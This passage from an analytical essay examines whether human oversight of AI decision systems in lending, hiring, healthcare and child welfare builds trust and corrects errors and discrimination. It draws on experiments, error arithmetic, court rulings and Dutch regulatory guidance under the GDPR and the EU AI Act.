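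Whether human involvement raises trust may also depend on who the human is. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force employed too few Black officers. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025), a much smaller study, asked 55 Colombian students to choose a guide for 30 situations. Those who trusted peers, adults and priests less were more likely to choose AI. With so few participants this is weak evidence, but it fits common sense, since an applicant who expects bank staff to be prejudiced won't be reassured by having one of them review her score.

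### The missing evidence about effectiveness

None of these experiments varies what participants are told about how often the overseer catches the software's errors, for example by telling one group that she catches half of them and another that she catches none. Such experiments seem to be rare.

Bracic and colleagues told respondents how good the AI was, but told them only whether a clinician was present, not how good the clinician was. The AI's performance mattered more than anything else in the study. Compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner, AI as good as a general practitioner raised the probability of choosing a visit by 19.1 percentage points, AI as good as a specialist by 24.8, and AI better than a specialist by 32.5. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration added 11.1 points.

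Even so, the clinician's presence was worth 18.4 points, about as much as the 19.1 points gained when the AI went from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one. If the effects add up, which Bracic and colleagues did not test, people would slightly prefer a clinician with AI at the level of a general practitioner to an AI that outperforms a specialist but works alone, because the clinician adds 18.4 points and the better AI adds only 13.4.

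That preference may be reasonable, since most people would expect a clinician to notice an absurd diagnosis. But it would be mistaken if the clinician only entered the AI's answer in the file, and the respondents had no way of knowing whether the clinician would do more than that.

This gap matters most to the dispute over trust. Critics of oversight rules fear that an overseer who does nothing wins as much trust as one who prevents harm, while the defenders' argument depends on trust responding to what overseers achieve. The existing experiments are compatible with both views. They suggest that people care about the human's role when it is described to them, but they don't test whether people care about results, or what people assume when told nothing.

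People will often know very little about the overseer, since nobody has to tell them. Laux's proposal to publish overseers' performance would give them more information, but only an experiment can show whether it would affect their trust.

### Stated trust and behaviour

People who read a description in an experiment are more attentive than most applicants or patients, yet many still misremember what the human and the AI did. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, 9.4% of the participants who started could not say afterwards who had given the advice. Schaffernak and colleagues excluded 10% of respondents in their second experiment for misremembering what the AI did and another 13% for misremembering when the doctor looked at it. If people forget the human's role within half an hour, a sentence about human involvement in a bank's terms and conditions probably has a smaller effect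 than the experiments suggest.

Another difficulty is that imagined decisions have no consequences. A respondent can insist on a clinician without waiting three weeks for an appointment. Bracic and colleagues told respondents that all visits cost the same, although a clinic with a doctor usually costs more to run than a booth.

The effects were often weaker when researchers measured something closer to behaviour. Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the fictitious service that had supposedly produced the advice. Among those who believed a physician had written the advice, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the chatbot and 22.9% for the combination. Neither AI version differed significantly from the physician. In the first experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues, a diagnosis suggested by AI lowered trust but did not significantly change people's willingness to follow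 the doctor's advice. That may be because every imagined visit ended with a worrying result, and frightened patients may accept treatment whatever they think of the software. The researchers cite a similar finding on mammograms, where people trusted AI less than physicians but would still have followed its recommendation to have a biopsy.

People can trust AI and still want to keep control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded 392 trials in which participants rated their trust in an AI system and then chose whether to reject its help, verify its work or delegate the task completely. Trust correlated with delegation (rank correlation 0.52), but in 172 of the roughly 217 high-trust trials (79%), participants still rejected the help or chose to verify the work. The participants were users of AI, not people whose loans or treatment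 depended on it, but the result suggests that a demand for oversight isn't necessarily a sign of distrust, and that meeting the demand may not increase trust much.

Attitudes may also change as AI improves. Most participants in these studies answered between 2022 and 2025, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. Since performance mattered most to Bracic's respondents, people who learn that a system outperforms specialists may care less about whether a clinician is also involved. More contact with AI could have the same effect. In GKI's *Trust may be the key to the spread of artificial intelligence*, a Hungarian poll of 1,000 people, frequent users trusted AI more, though people who trust AI are also more likely to use it. In the Swiss survey, however, acceptance fell as AI became more capable and familiar. An oversight rule that reassures people today could become unnecessary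 for that purpose, or no longer be enough.

### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether people respond to the human or to the results, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could invite 3,200 people to apply for a small grant and let software decide who meets the conditions. Each applicant would face one of four procedures:

| | 10% of decisions are wrong | 5% of decisions are wrong |
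|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | Basic software | Better software |
| Reviewer | Basic software and a reviewer who corrects nothing | Basic software and a reviewer who corrects half of the errors |

Half of the applicants in each cell would learn only whether a person reviews the decisions. The other half would also learn how many decisions are wrong and how many errors the reviewer, if there is one, corrects. That makes eight groups of 400, enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups about 80% of the time.

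The researchers would ask all applicants how much they trust the procedure, then let them choose between it and an official who decides without software but takes longer. Later they would record who appeals and who applies again. The first group of applicants could hardly tell from a single decision whether the procedure is wrong 5% or 10% of the time, so their answers would show how the mere presence of a reviewer affects trust. The informed applicants' answers would show whether people care about a reviewer's results once they know them.

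If informed applicants trusted and used the procedure with the useless reviewer as much as the one with the effective reviewer, the critics would be right that a human's presence alone wins trust. If they instead trusted and used it only as much as the basic software, publishing overseers' results could make trust depend on how effective they are. Applicants might also prefer the effective reviewer to the better software, although both procedures get 5% of decisions wrong. That would mean that people value something besides accuracy in a human reviewer, such as the chance to explain themselves, and that an overseer could raise trust even where better software would prevent as many errors.

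Applicants who aren't told how little a useless reviewer does would probably overestimate her role, so the researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards and correct any wrong refusals. A small grant matters much less than a mortgage or a cancer diagnosis, so a bank or hospital would need to repeat the experiment with its own customers or patients. It could do so ethically by comparing its current reviewers with better trained ones instead of adding useless ones.

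## Whether human overseers correct errors and discrimination

Human overseers improve decisions when they correct wrong outputs and worsen them when they override right ones. The balance depends partly on the system's accuracy, because a more accurate system leaves overseers fewer errors to correct and more right outputs that they could wrongly override.

### How good an overseer has to be

Suppose a bank's scoring software is right with probability *a*. The loan officer catches a share *h* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. Each decision is yes or no, so whenever she overrides an error she reaches the right answer. The software alone gets a share 1 − *a* of the decisions wrong. With the officer, the share is (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) + *fa*, which is smaller only if

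*h*(1 − *a*) > *fa*.

This means that more than half of her overrides must be right. For 1,000 applications, an officer who catches half of the errors breaks even at these points:

| Software's accuracy | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she can spoil | Highest tolerable *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 of 300 | 150 of 700 | 21.4% |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 0.5% |

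By the same condition, an officer is useful only if the software's accuracy is below *h*/(*h* + *f*). If she catches half of the errors (*h* = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of the correct decisions (*f* = 0.1), this threshold is 83%. She therefore improves the decisions of software that is right 80% of the time, but makes them worse if the bank switches to software that is right 90% of the time, even though she still catches and spoils the same proportions.

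The welfare caseworkers in the previous fraud detection example rejected 70% of the flags on honest claimants and 20% of those on fraudulent ones. They did much more good than harm because only 40% of the flags were right. If 90% of 10,000 flags had been right, caseworkers rejecting flags at the same rates would have prevented 700 wrongful accusations and let 1,800 fraudulent claims through.

The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of their value. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) separates how much people rely on AI from how well they do so. For example, two officers might each override 100 of 1,000 decisions by software that got 100 wrong. If 80 of the first officer's overrides are right, the final decisions contain 40 errors, 20 that the officer missed and 20 that the officer introduced. If only 20 of the second officer's overrides are right, the final decisions contain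 160 errors.

In practice, *h* probably falls as software improves. People are especially likely to miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out, so very accurate output can be harder to check. An officer who catches half of the errors when one decision in ten is wrong may catch a far smaller share when one in a hundred is wrong.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the errors that the officer corrects would have done average harm *c*₁ and the errors she adds do average harm *c*₂, oversight is worthwhile only if *c*₁*h*(1 − *a*) > *c*₂*fa*. Oversight can therefore be worthwhile even if it increases the number of errors, or not worthwhile even if it reduces it. Suppose the officer corrects 50 wrong refusals but also overrides the software to grant 90 loans to people who then default. She has added a net 40 errors. But if a bad loan does one unit of harm and a wrong refusal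 does two, she has prevented 100 units of harm and caused 90.

Now suppose she corrects the same 50 refusals but makes only 18 bad loans, for 32 fewer errors overall. If the bank earns €500 on a good loan and loses €5,000 on a bad one, it gains €25,000 from her corrections and loses €90,000 on her bad loans. The bank would prefer to use the software alone, while the 50 applicants would prefer to have the officer review its decisions. Article 14 is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the bank's profit doesn't show whether her oversight achieves the law's aim.

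Averages can also be misleading. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that frequent small benefits can hide rare but catastrophic failures. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy at a power station might still be worth having if she prevents the one error that would destroy it.

### Experiments with people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

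People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The results depended heavily on the task and on who was stronger:

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between given options | −0.27 |
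| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The last row matters most for oversight of good software because its comparison is with the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own opinion.

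They illustrate this with one team's experiments, in which an AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews correctly only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI's results without them. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI got 27% of the birds wrong and only 10% of the joint answers were wrong, people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

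These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because they used much weaker AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

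Only 171 of the 1,955 results can be used for the second comparison, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and humans checked only a small part of their work. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models were probably older than those in use in late 2026. Still, the new result comes from almost entirely different studies, so the first is less likely to have been due to chance.

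Both analyses average results across very different tasks, so they can't predict how a particular bank's officers will perform. They do suggest that the officers would need a specific advantage over the software, such as information it lacks. In the newer analysis, combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues did not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

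### Why people spoil good advice and accept bad advice

An overseer can fail the break-even test by rejecting too many good outputs, which makes *f* too high, or by accepting too many bad ones, which makes *h* too low. Algorithm aversion leads to the first error and automation bias to the second.

Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025) focus on the first problem in *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on their work and gives examples from medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. In each, people using AI often did worse than the AI alone.

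The article offers three explanations. People underestimate how accurate these systems are, even after seeing the statistics. They tend to trust advice more when they think it comes from a person. And someone who is responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, so just approving the AI's answer feels wrong. The last explanation raises a difficulty for the AI Act. If a bank tells its officer that she is responsible for every decision, she may look harder for errors, but she may also override correct decisions to show that she is doing her job.

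*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

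In the break-even calculation, the most experienced radiologists had an *h* of 45.5% and an *f* of 17.7%, so they would improve on an AI system only if it was right less than 72% of the time. For the least experienced, the limit would be 49%. These estimates are rough because they count every wrong category equally, although some mistakes would not change the patient's treatment, and because they assume that the radiologists would behave the same way with a better system.

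The two problems can also occur together. In the experiment, the radiologists changed nearly a fifth of the right suggestions and failed to correct most of the wrong ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. So training people to be generally more sceptical of AI, or more willing to accept its advice, may only replace one kind of error with the other.

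### Systems that are much better than their overseers

AI can now be much more accurate than the people who would oversee it. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

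These figures indicate how difficult it would be for physicians to oversee the system, though they don't measure how well physicians would do it. Suppose a physician could correct 36% of the system's errors on the very hard cases, the same share as she diagnoses correctly by herself. If she also overrode more than 7.4% of its correct diagnoses, the results would be worse than if the system had worked alone. The share of errors she corrects could well be lower than 36%, since cases the system gets wrong are probably hard for her too. It could be higher if she and the system tend to make different mistakes, or if she can examine a real patient and notice something that is not in the file.

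*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that a person can oversee a narrow tool with a known accuracy and a simple output, such as a score. When general-purpose AI carries out a whole analysis instead, the reviewer may have to redo it to check it, and then the police save no time by using AI.

Checking does not always take as much work as doing the task. A detective can check whether a quotation appears in a witness statement much faster than she could write the report containing it. Checking for omissions is more likely to take that much work, because she may have to read all the statements herself to notice that the report leaves out an important witness.

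One response is to have people review only the cases where they are likely to help. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 cases it marks as uncertain. Suppose also that an officer corrects half of the errors she reviews but wrongly changes a tenth of the correct decisions. If she reviewed all 1,000 cases, the number of errors would rise to 140. If she reviewed only the 200 uncertain cases, she would correct 30 errors and add 14, so the number would fall to 84.

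HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. But if people reviewed only ambiguous cases, the 40 errors that the software made with high confidence would remain, as would any discrimination in those decisions. The method also works only if the software flags the cases that are difficult for it.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through many steps, describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other to reach the same target of 76% reliability. The study also cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

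### Call screeners who corrected faulty scores

The best evidence for human oversight comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Green cited as an exception to the generally poor record of overseers. Staff decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a very high risk that a child will have to be removed from home, it labels the call a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

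Because of a technical fault, the software calculated some of its inputs wrongly, often reading them as zero, and so displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did:

- Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others.
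- Among calls that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.
- Screeners investigated 66% of all the calls that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that it had labelled by mistake.

The screeners also seem to have found families who needed help. Among the investigated calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

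The screeners were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels but also about a third of all mandatory labels. Many overrides of correct labels may have been justified, because the score was only one factor in the decision and a screener could learn from the caller that a child was already safe with a relative. If every such override were an error, overriding at these rates would reduce errors only if roughly four in ten labels were wrong.

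Several conditions probably helped. Screeners could hear the allegation and look up the records themselves, so they still had the correct information when the software misread it. They had learned the job before the software was introduced, and they were allowed to disagree with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these conditions mattered, and they ask whether screeners who had never worked without the software would do as well.

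The study also doesn't compare the screeners with correctly functioning software working alone. It does show that people can catch a fault nobody had anticipated. This is an important reason for having overseers, and experiments with properly functioning software cannot test it.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment on discrimination

It is harder to measure whether overseers correct discrimination than whether they correct errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer who protects job applicants' rights under Article 14 would have to follow EU non-discrimination law rather than the provider's statistical measure of fairness. That law depends heavily on context, so there is often no agreed right answer to compare the overseer's decision with. Researchers can still measure whether gender or nationality affects who gets a job or a loan.

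The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, did this in a large experiment with hiring and banking professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, give the full results. The experiment had three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. For the hiring task, they added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, each received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.
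2. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI considered gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.
3. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

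The professionals did not choose well, with or without AI:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repayment by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

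Without AI, participants did no better than if they had chosen at random. Access to AI did not improve their choices, although they would have earned more by following it. That advantage may be exaggerated, however. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* explains that the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the finished models, so the models may look more reliable than they are.

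Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Someone who followed the AI for one pair in ten and chose at random for the rest would also average 55%.

The effect of the advice may be even smaller than five points. The professionals without AI also favoured applicants with higher incomes and better interviews, as both AIs did, so they would probably have chosen the AI's candidate slightly more than half of the time without any advice. Still, the AI's grades had some influence, because professionals were more likely to choose an applicant with a better grade even after the researchers allowed for the applicant's characteristics.

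An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, is therefore more informative in saying that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and the generic AI mainly in that they paid little attention to either.

Without AI, professionals were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose a woman than a man with otherwise the same characteristics. This was slightly more than the effect of one step up in income (3.3 points) or interview score (3.2 points). Professionals were also 3.5 points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. Italian applicants were a further 2.8 points less likely to be chosen, but this difference was not statistically significant. Together, these estimates suggest that German professionals chose the Italian applicant in about 44% of otherwise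 equal pairs, and Italian professionals did so in about 51%.

With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. With the generic AI, professionals overall became less likely to choose Italians, and the change was larger among Italian professionals. The generic AI's effect on gender bias is less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that it introduced a bias against women, but in the detailed results they find that it reduced the existing bias against men overall and produced a bias against women among male professionals.

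They conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. That is correct, but they compare professionals who had AI with professionals who had none. Judging oversight also requires knowing how much the generic AI would have discriminated by itself. It gave gender its highest weight, so it would probably have favoured men much more than the professionals did. By mostly ignoring its advice, the professionals may have unintentionally prevented a good deal of discrimination. Choosing at random would have prevented even more, but it would also have discarded everything useful in the AI's advice.

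The comparison is less favourable to the overseers of the fair AI, which did not consider nationality. German professionals who used it still preferred Germans, so they introduced a bias that the software lacked, though software can also discriminate indirectly, for instance if income differs between the two countries.

Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether AI helps people discriminate more precisely in favour of the applicants they prefer, and found no sign that it does. Professionals who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, but these preferences had about the same effect with either AI as without one.

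The professionals had little insight into how they were using the AI. Those with the fair AI considered it no fairer than the others considered the generic one, although the researchers had told them how each worked. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A bank would therefore learn little by asking its officers whether they check the software critically.

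In interviews with 13 of the participants, professionals tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override AI. An officer at a bank with a discriminatory lending policy might therefore fail to correct the software's bias because it matches what her managers want.

### Other evidence that overseers introduce bias

People can also introduce bias by responding differently to the same score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score still made worse predictions than the algorithm. The scores also affected their predictions unequally by race, raising predicted risk for Black defendants and lowering it for white defendants. Gaube and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence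 that oversight itself can introduce errors and bias.

The participants were laypeople, so the result might not apply to judges, but evidence from Kentucky suggests that something similar can happen in court. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's study of bail decisions after the state introduced risk scores. The gap between the jailing rates of Black and white defendants grew because judges in counties with more white residents followed the scores more often, and because judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

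An auditor who examined only the scores would have missed both effects. Two defendants with the same score can still be treated unequally because one judge accepts the score and another does not.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such effect in Allegheny County. After the county introduced the software, screeners investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children. They were also about as likely to investigate the highest-risk cases in poor neighbourhoods as in richer ones. So overseers do not inevitably increase disparities, even when they have considerable discretion.

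### From the laboratory to the workplace

We can learn little about trained staff from most of the experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of them used novices, and seven used simulated AI. The Joint Research Centre recruited professionals but gave them tasks they don't do at work. They had to predict how many sums a stranger could solve or how much of a gift-like loan the stranger would return.

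Laboratory tasks can make overseers look worse than they are. The professionals in that experiment saw only the information that the AI had, so they could hardly notice anything it had missed. A real loan officer can phone an applicant and learn that the income in her file is out of date. The call screeners' success in Pennsylvania probably depended on this kind of information.

Experience might help too, if people learn from it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) call human learning an understudied but promising way to improve how people and AI work together. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they never found out whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. A bank could provide this feedback by telling its loan officers which of their overrides had led to repaid loans.

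On the other hand, laboratory experiments can make overseers look better than they would on the job. Choosing between 12 pairs of applicants is less tedious than reviewing 12,000 files. Researchers also tend to include many errors, since they would otherwise learn little about how people respond to them, whereas an officer who might see one error a week has less reason to stay alert.

An increase in the number of cases can outweigh an improvement in the software. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews new applications. AI triples the number of applications, and better screening halves the share of harmful ones that get through, so the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

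Field data could show the net result of these effects, but a bank's records of overrides are not enough. If a loan officer overrides the software's refusal and the customer repays the loan, she was probably right. If she overrides an approval, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so it cannot tell whether she was too cautious. It could learn more by asking independent reviewers to decide a random sample of the same applications without seeing either her decision or the software's. If it is willing to accept some losses, it could also grant a small random sample of the loans she would have refused.

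To check for discrimination, the bank could compare the software's recommendations with the final decisions, a comparison missing from the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Suppose the software recommends approval for 70% of established residents and 55% of recent immigrants with similar finances, and after the officers' review the bank approves 68% and 62%. The officers have reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 6. The bank would still have to check repayments to find out whether the officers had corrected the software's mistakes or made loans that people could not afford.

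## Whether effective oversight can be defined, tested and enforced

A bank with good records can find out whether its loan officers correct more errors than they add. To enforce a duty of effective oversight, a regulator must also decide how good the officers have to be, find the banks that fall short, and prove this to a court. Critics doubt that anyone can define the duty precisely enough for this, while defenders think better rules would make it possible. Data protection authorities have faced a similar problem since 2018.

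### Token involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, so the authorities had to say how much human involvement takes a decision outside it. Their 2018 guidance rules out token gestures and says that organisations cannot avoid the rule "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An officer who confirms refusals without reading the files clearly fails this test. It is harder to say whether she passes if she reads each file for three minutes and overrides one refusal in a hundred.

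In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. In a letter published by the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government summarised the rule: if the outcome depends mainly on the score, the decision is automated even if a human makes it in the end.

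The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. Otherwise the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

Under this test a regulator can compare the scores with the decisions, without needing to know what an officer was thinking. But that comparison can mislead. If a bank refuses 985 of 1,000 applicants with poor scores, its officers may never have opened a file, or they may have read every file and agreed with accurate scores. The Court also didn't set a percentage of decisions that must match the scores before a bank counts as drawing "strongly" on them.

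In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier conclude from the ruling that a bank can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make what the GDPR counts as automated decisions. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the bank organises its oversight, while the Court considered the whole process of granting a loan. A bank that trains its officers well could therefore still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if they nearly always follow the score.

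The Dutch data protection authority has tried to make the test more concrete. It published draft guidance for consultation in March 2025 and the final guidance on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the final guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance.

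The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) shows how much effective oversight depends on details. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human reviewer can see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a manager notices that a warning is about the wrong employee but can't correct it, having never learned how to do so in the system.

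The Dutch regulator's draft guidance sets no threshold that human oversight must meet. The regulator wrote that there is no ideal review time because it depends on the context, and that the document was not a checklist. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations that responded wanted to know what legal status the guidance would have.

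The draft does suggest ways to test reviewers. An organisation can count how often they reject the algorithm's output, give them some cases to decide without it, and carry out "mystery shopping", in which it introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether they notice. The authority warns that monitoring can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. In Poland, job centre staff rarely made corrections. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check any corrections they made. A regulator that wants reliable override figures therefore has to make sure employers don't punish overrides.

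The same authority soon had to apply its ideas to the Dutch tax administration, which uses more than 100 tools to select people or tax returns for extra attention. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the Dutch Data Protection Authority's annexes to a letter to the agency, reports that the agency claimed human involvement for more than three-quarters of the tools. Almost 15% had none, and for a few the agency didn't know. The agency had assessed the effects on data protection for fewer than 10% of the tools and had tested very few for bias. The authority did not accept the claim of human involvement as sufficient, so it told the agency to examine whether the involvement was meaningful and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

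Both sides can cite this case. The authority had a workable idea of what to look for and refused to accept a human's presence as proof of effective oversight. But the GDPR had applied for seven years by then, and one of the country's most powerful agencies still hadn't shown that its reviewers did anything useful.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The Commission included the reference to automation bias in the 2021 draft with little explanation. The European Parliament explained it more fully in an opinion, which referred to experiments and warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier find it somewhat arbitrary that the Act names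 this bias and no other.

They suggest that the wording may be cautious because psychologists are still finding out what causes automation bias in work with AI and what reduces it, so legislators could hardly require providers to eliminate it.

Awareness is a poor substitute, though, because an officer can know about automation bias and still confirm a wrong refusal at the end of a long shift. A lighter workload might reduce her bias without making her more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will treat the duty as a mere notice requirement and put a warning in the manual. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, so a measure against bias has to work. This reading is sensible, but a court could also hold that a provider has "enabled" awareness by supplying clear instructions and a good interface.

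The Act also mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the bank controls many of its causes, such as tiredness, workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the "training" and "support" that deployers owe their overseers under Article 26 as including measures against the bias. They also note that a provider could comply most safely by making officers suspicious of everything, which would harm the bank and its customers when officers rejected good recommendations.

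A provider can exempt a system in an Annex III area from these duties by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only checks a finished human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence that assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system anyway, and that no authority reviews the provider's decision before the system goes on sale. The exemption matters less for credit scoring and most hiring tools, because an Annex III system that profiles people always counts as high-risk under the Act.

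Even where the duty applies, proving bias in a single decision is very difficult. Suppose an attentive officer misses half of the software's errors and an inattentive one misses 90%. Missing one particular error is weak evidence of inattention, because an inattentive officer is only 1.8 times as likely to miss it as an attentive one. Missing ten out of ten similar errors is much stronger evidence, since an inattentive officer would do so about 35% of the time and an attentive one about 0.1% of the time. But an applicant who sues usually knows only about the decision in her own case.

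A court could order an experiment to test whether officers at the bank are prone to the bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this would usually cost too much and take too long. Standardised tests might become available, but they may not settle the question. Psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, which is supposed to measure unconscious prejudice, predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the training material and the time stamps of the decisions.

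If the time stamps show four seconds per file, however, a regulator can argue that the bank failed to give its officers the necessary support, without having to prove what they were thinking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites an Austrian ruling along these lines, which requires organisations to train and instruct their reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Enforcing good working conditions is much easier than proving a bias, and breaches of the provider's or deployer's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But good conditions don't guarantee good decisions, so a regulator that wants effective oversight has to measure the results too.

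### Two ways to test a hiring tool

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum compare checklists with empirical testing. Auditors use a checklist to establish whether an organisation has taken certain steps. In empirical testing, researchers observe whether overseers notice and correct bad outputs.

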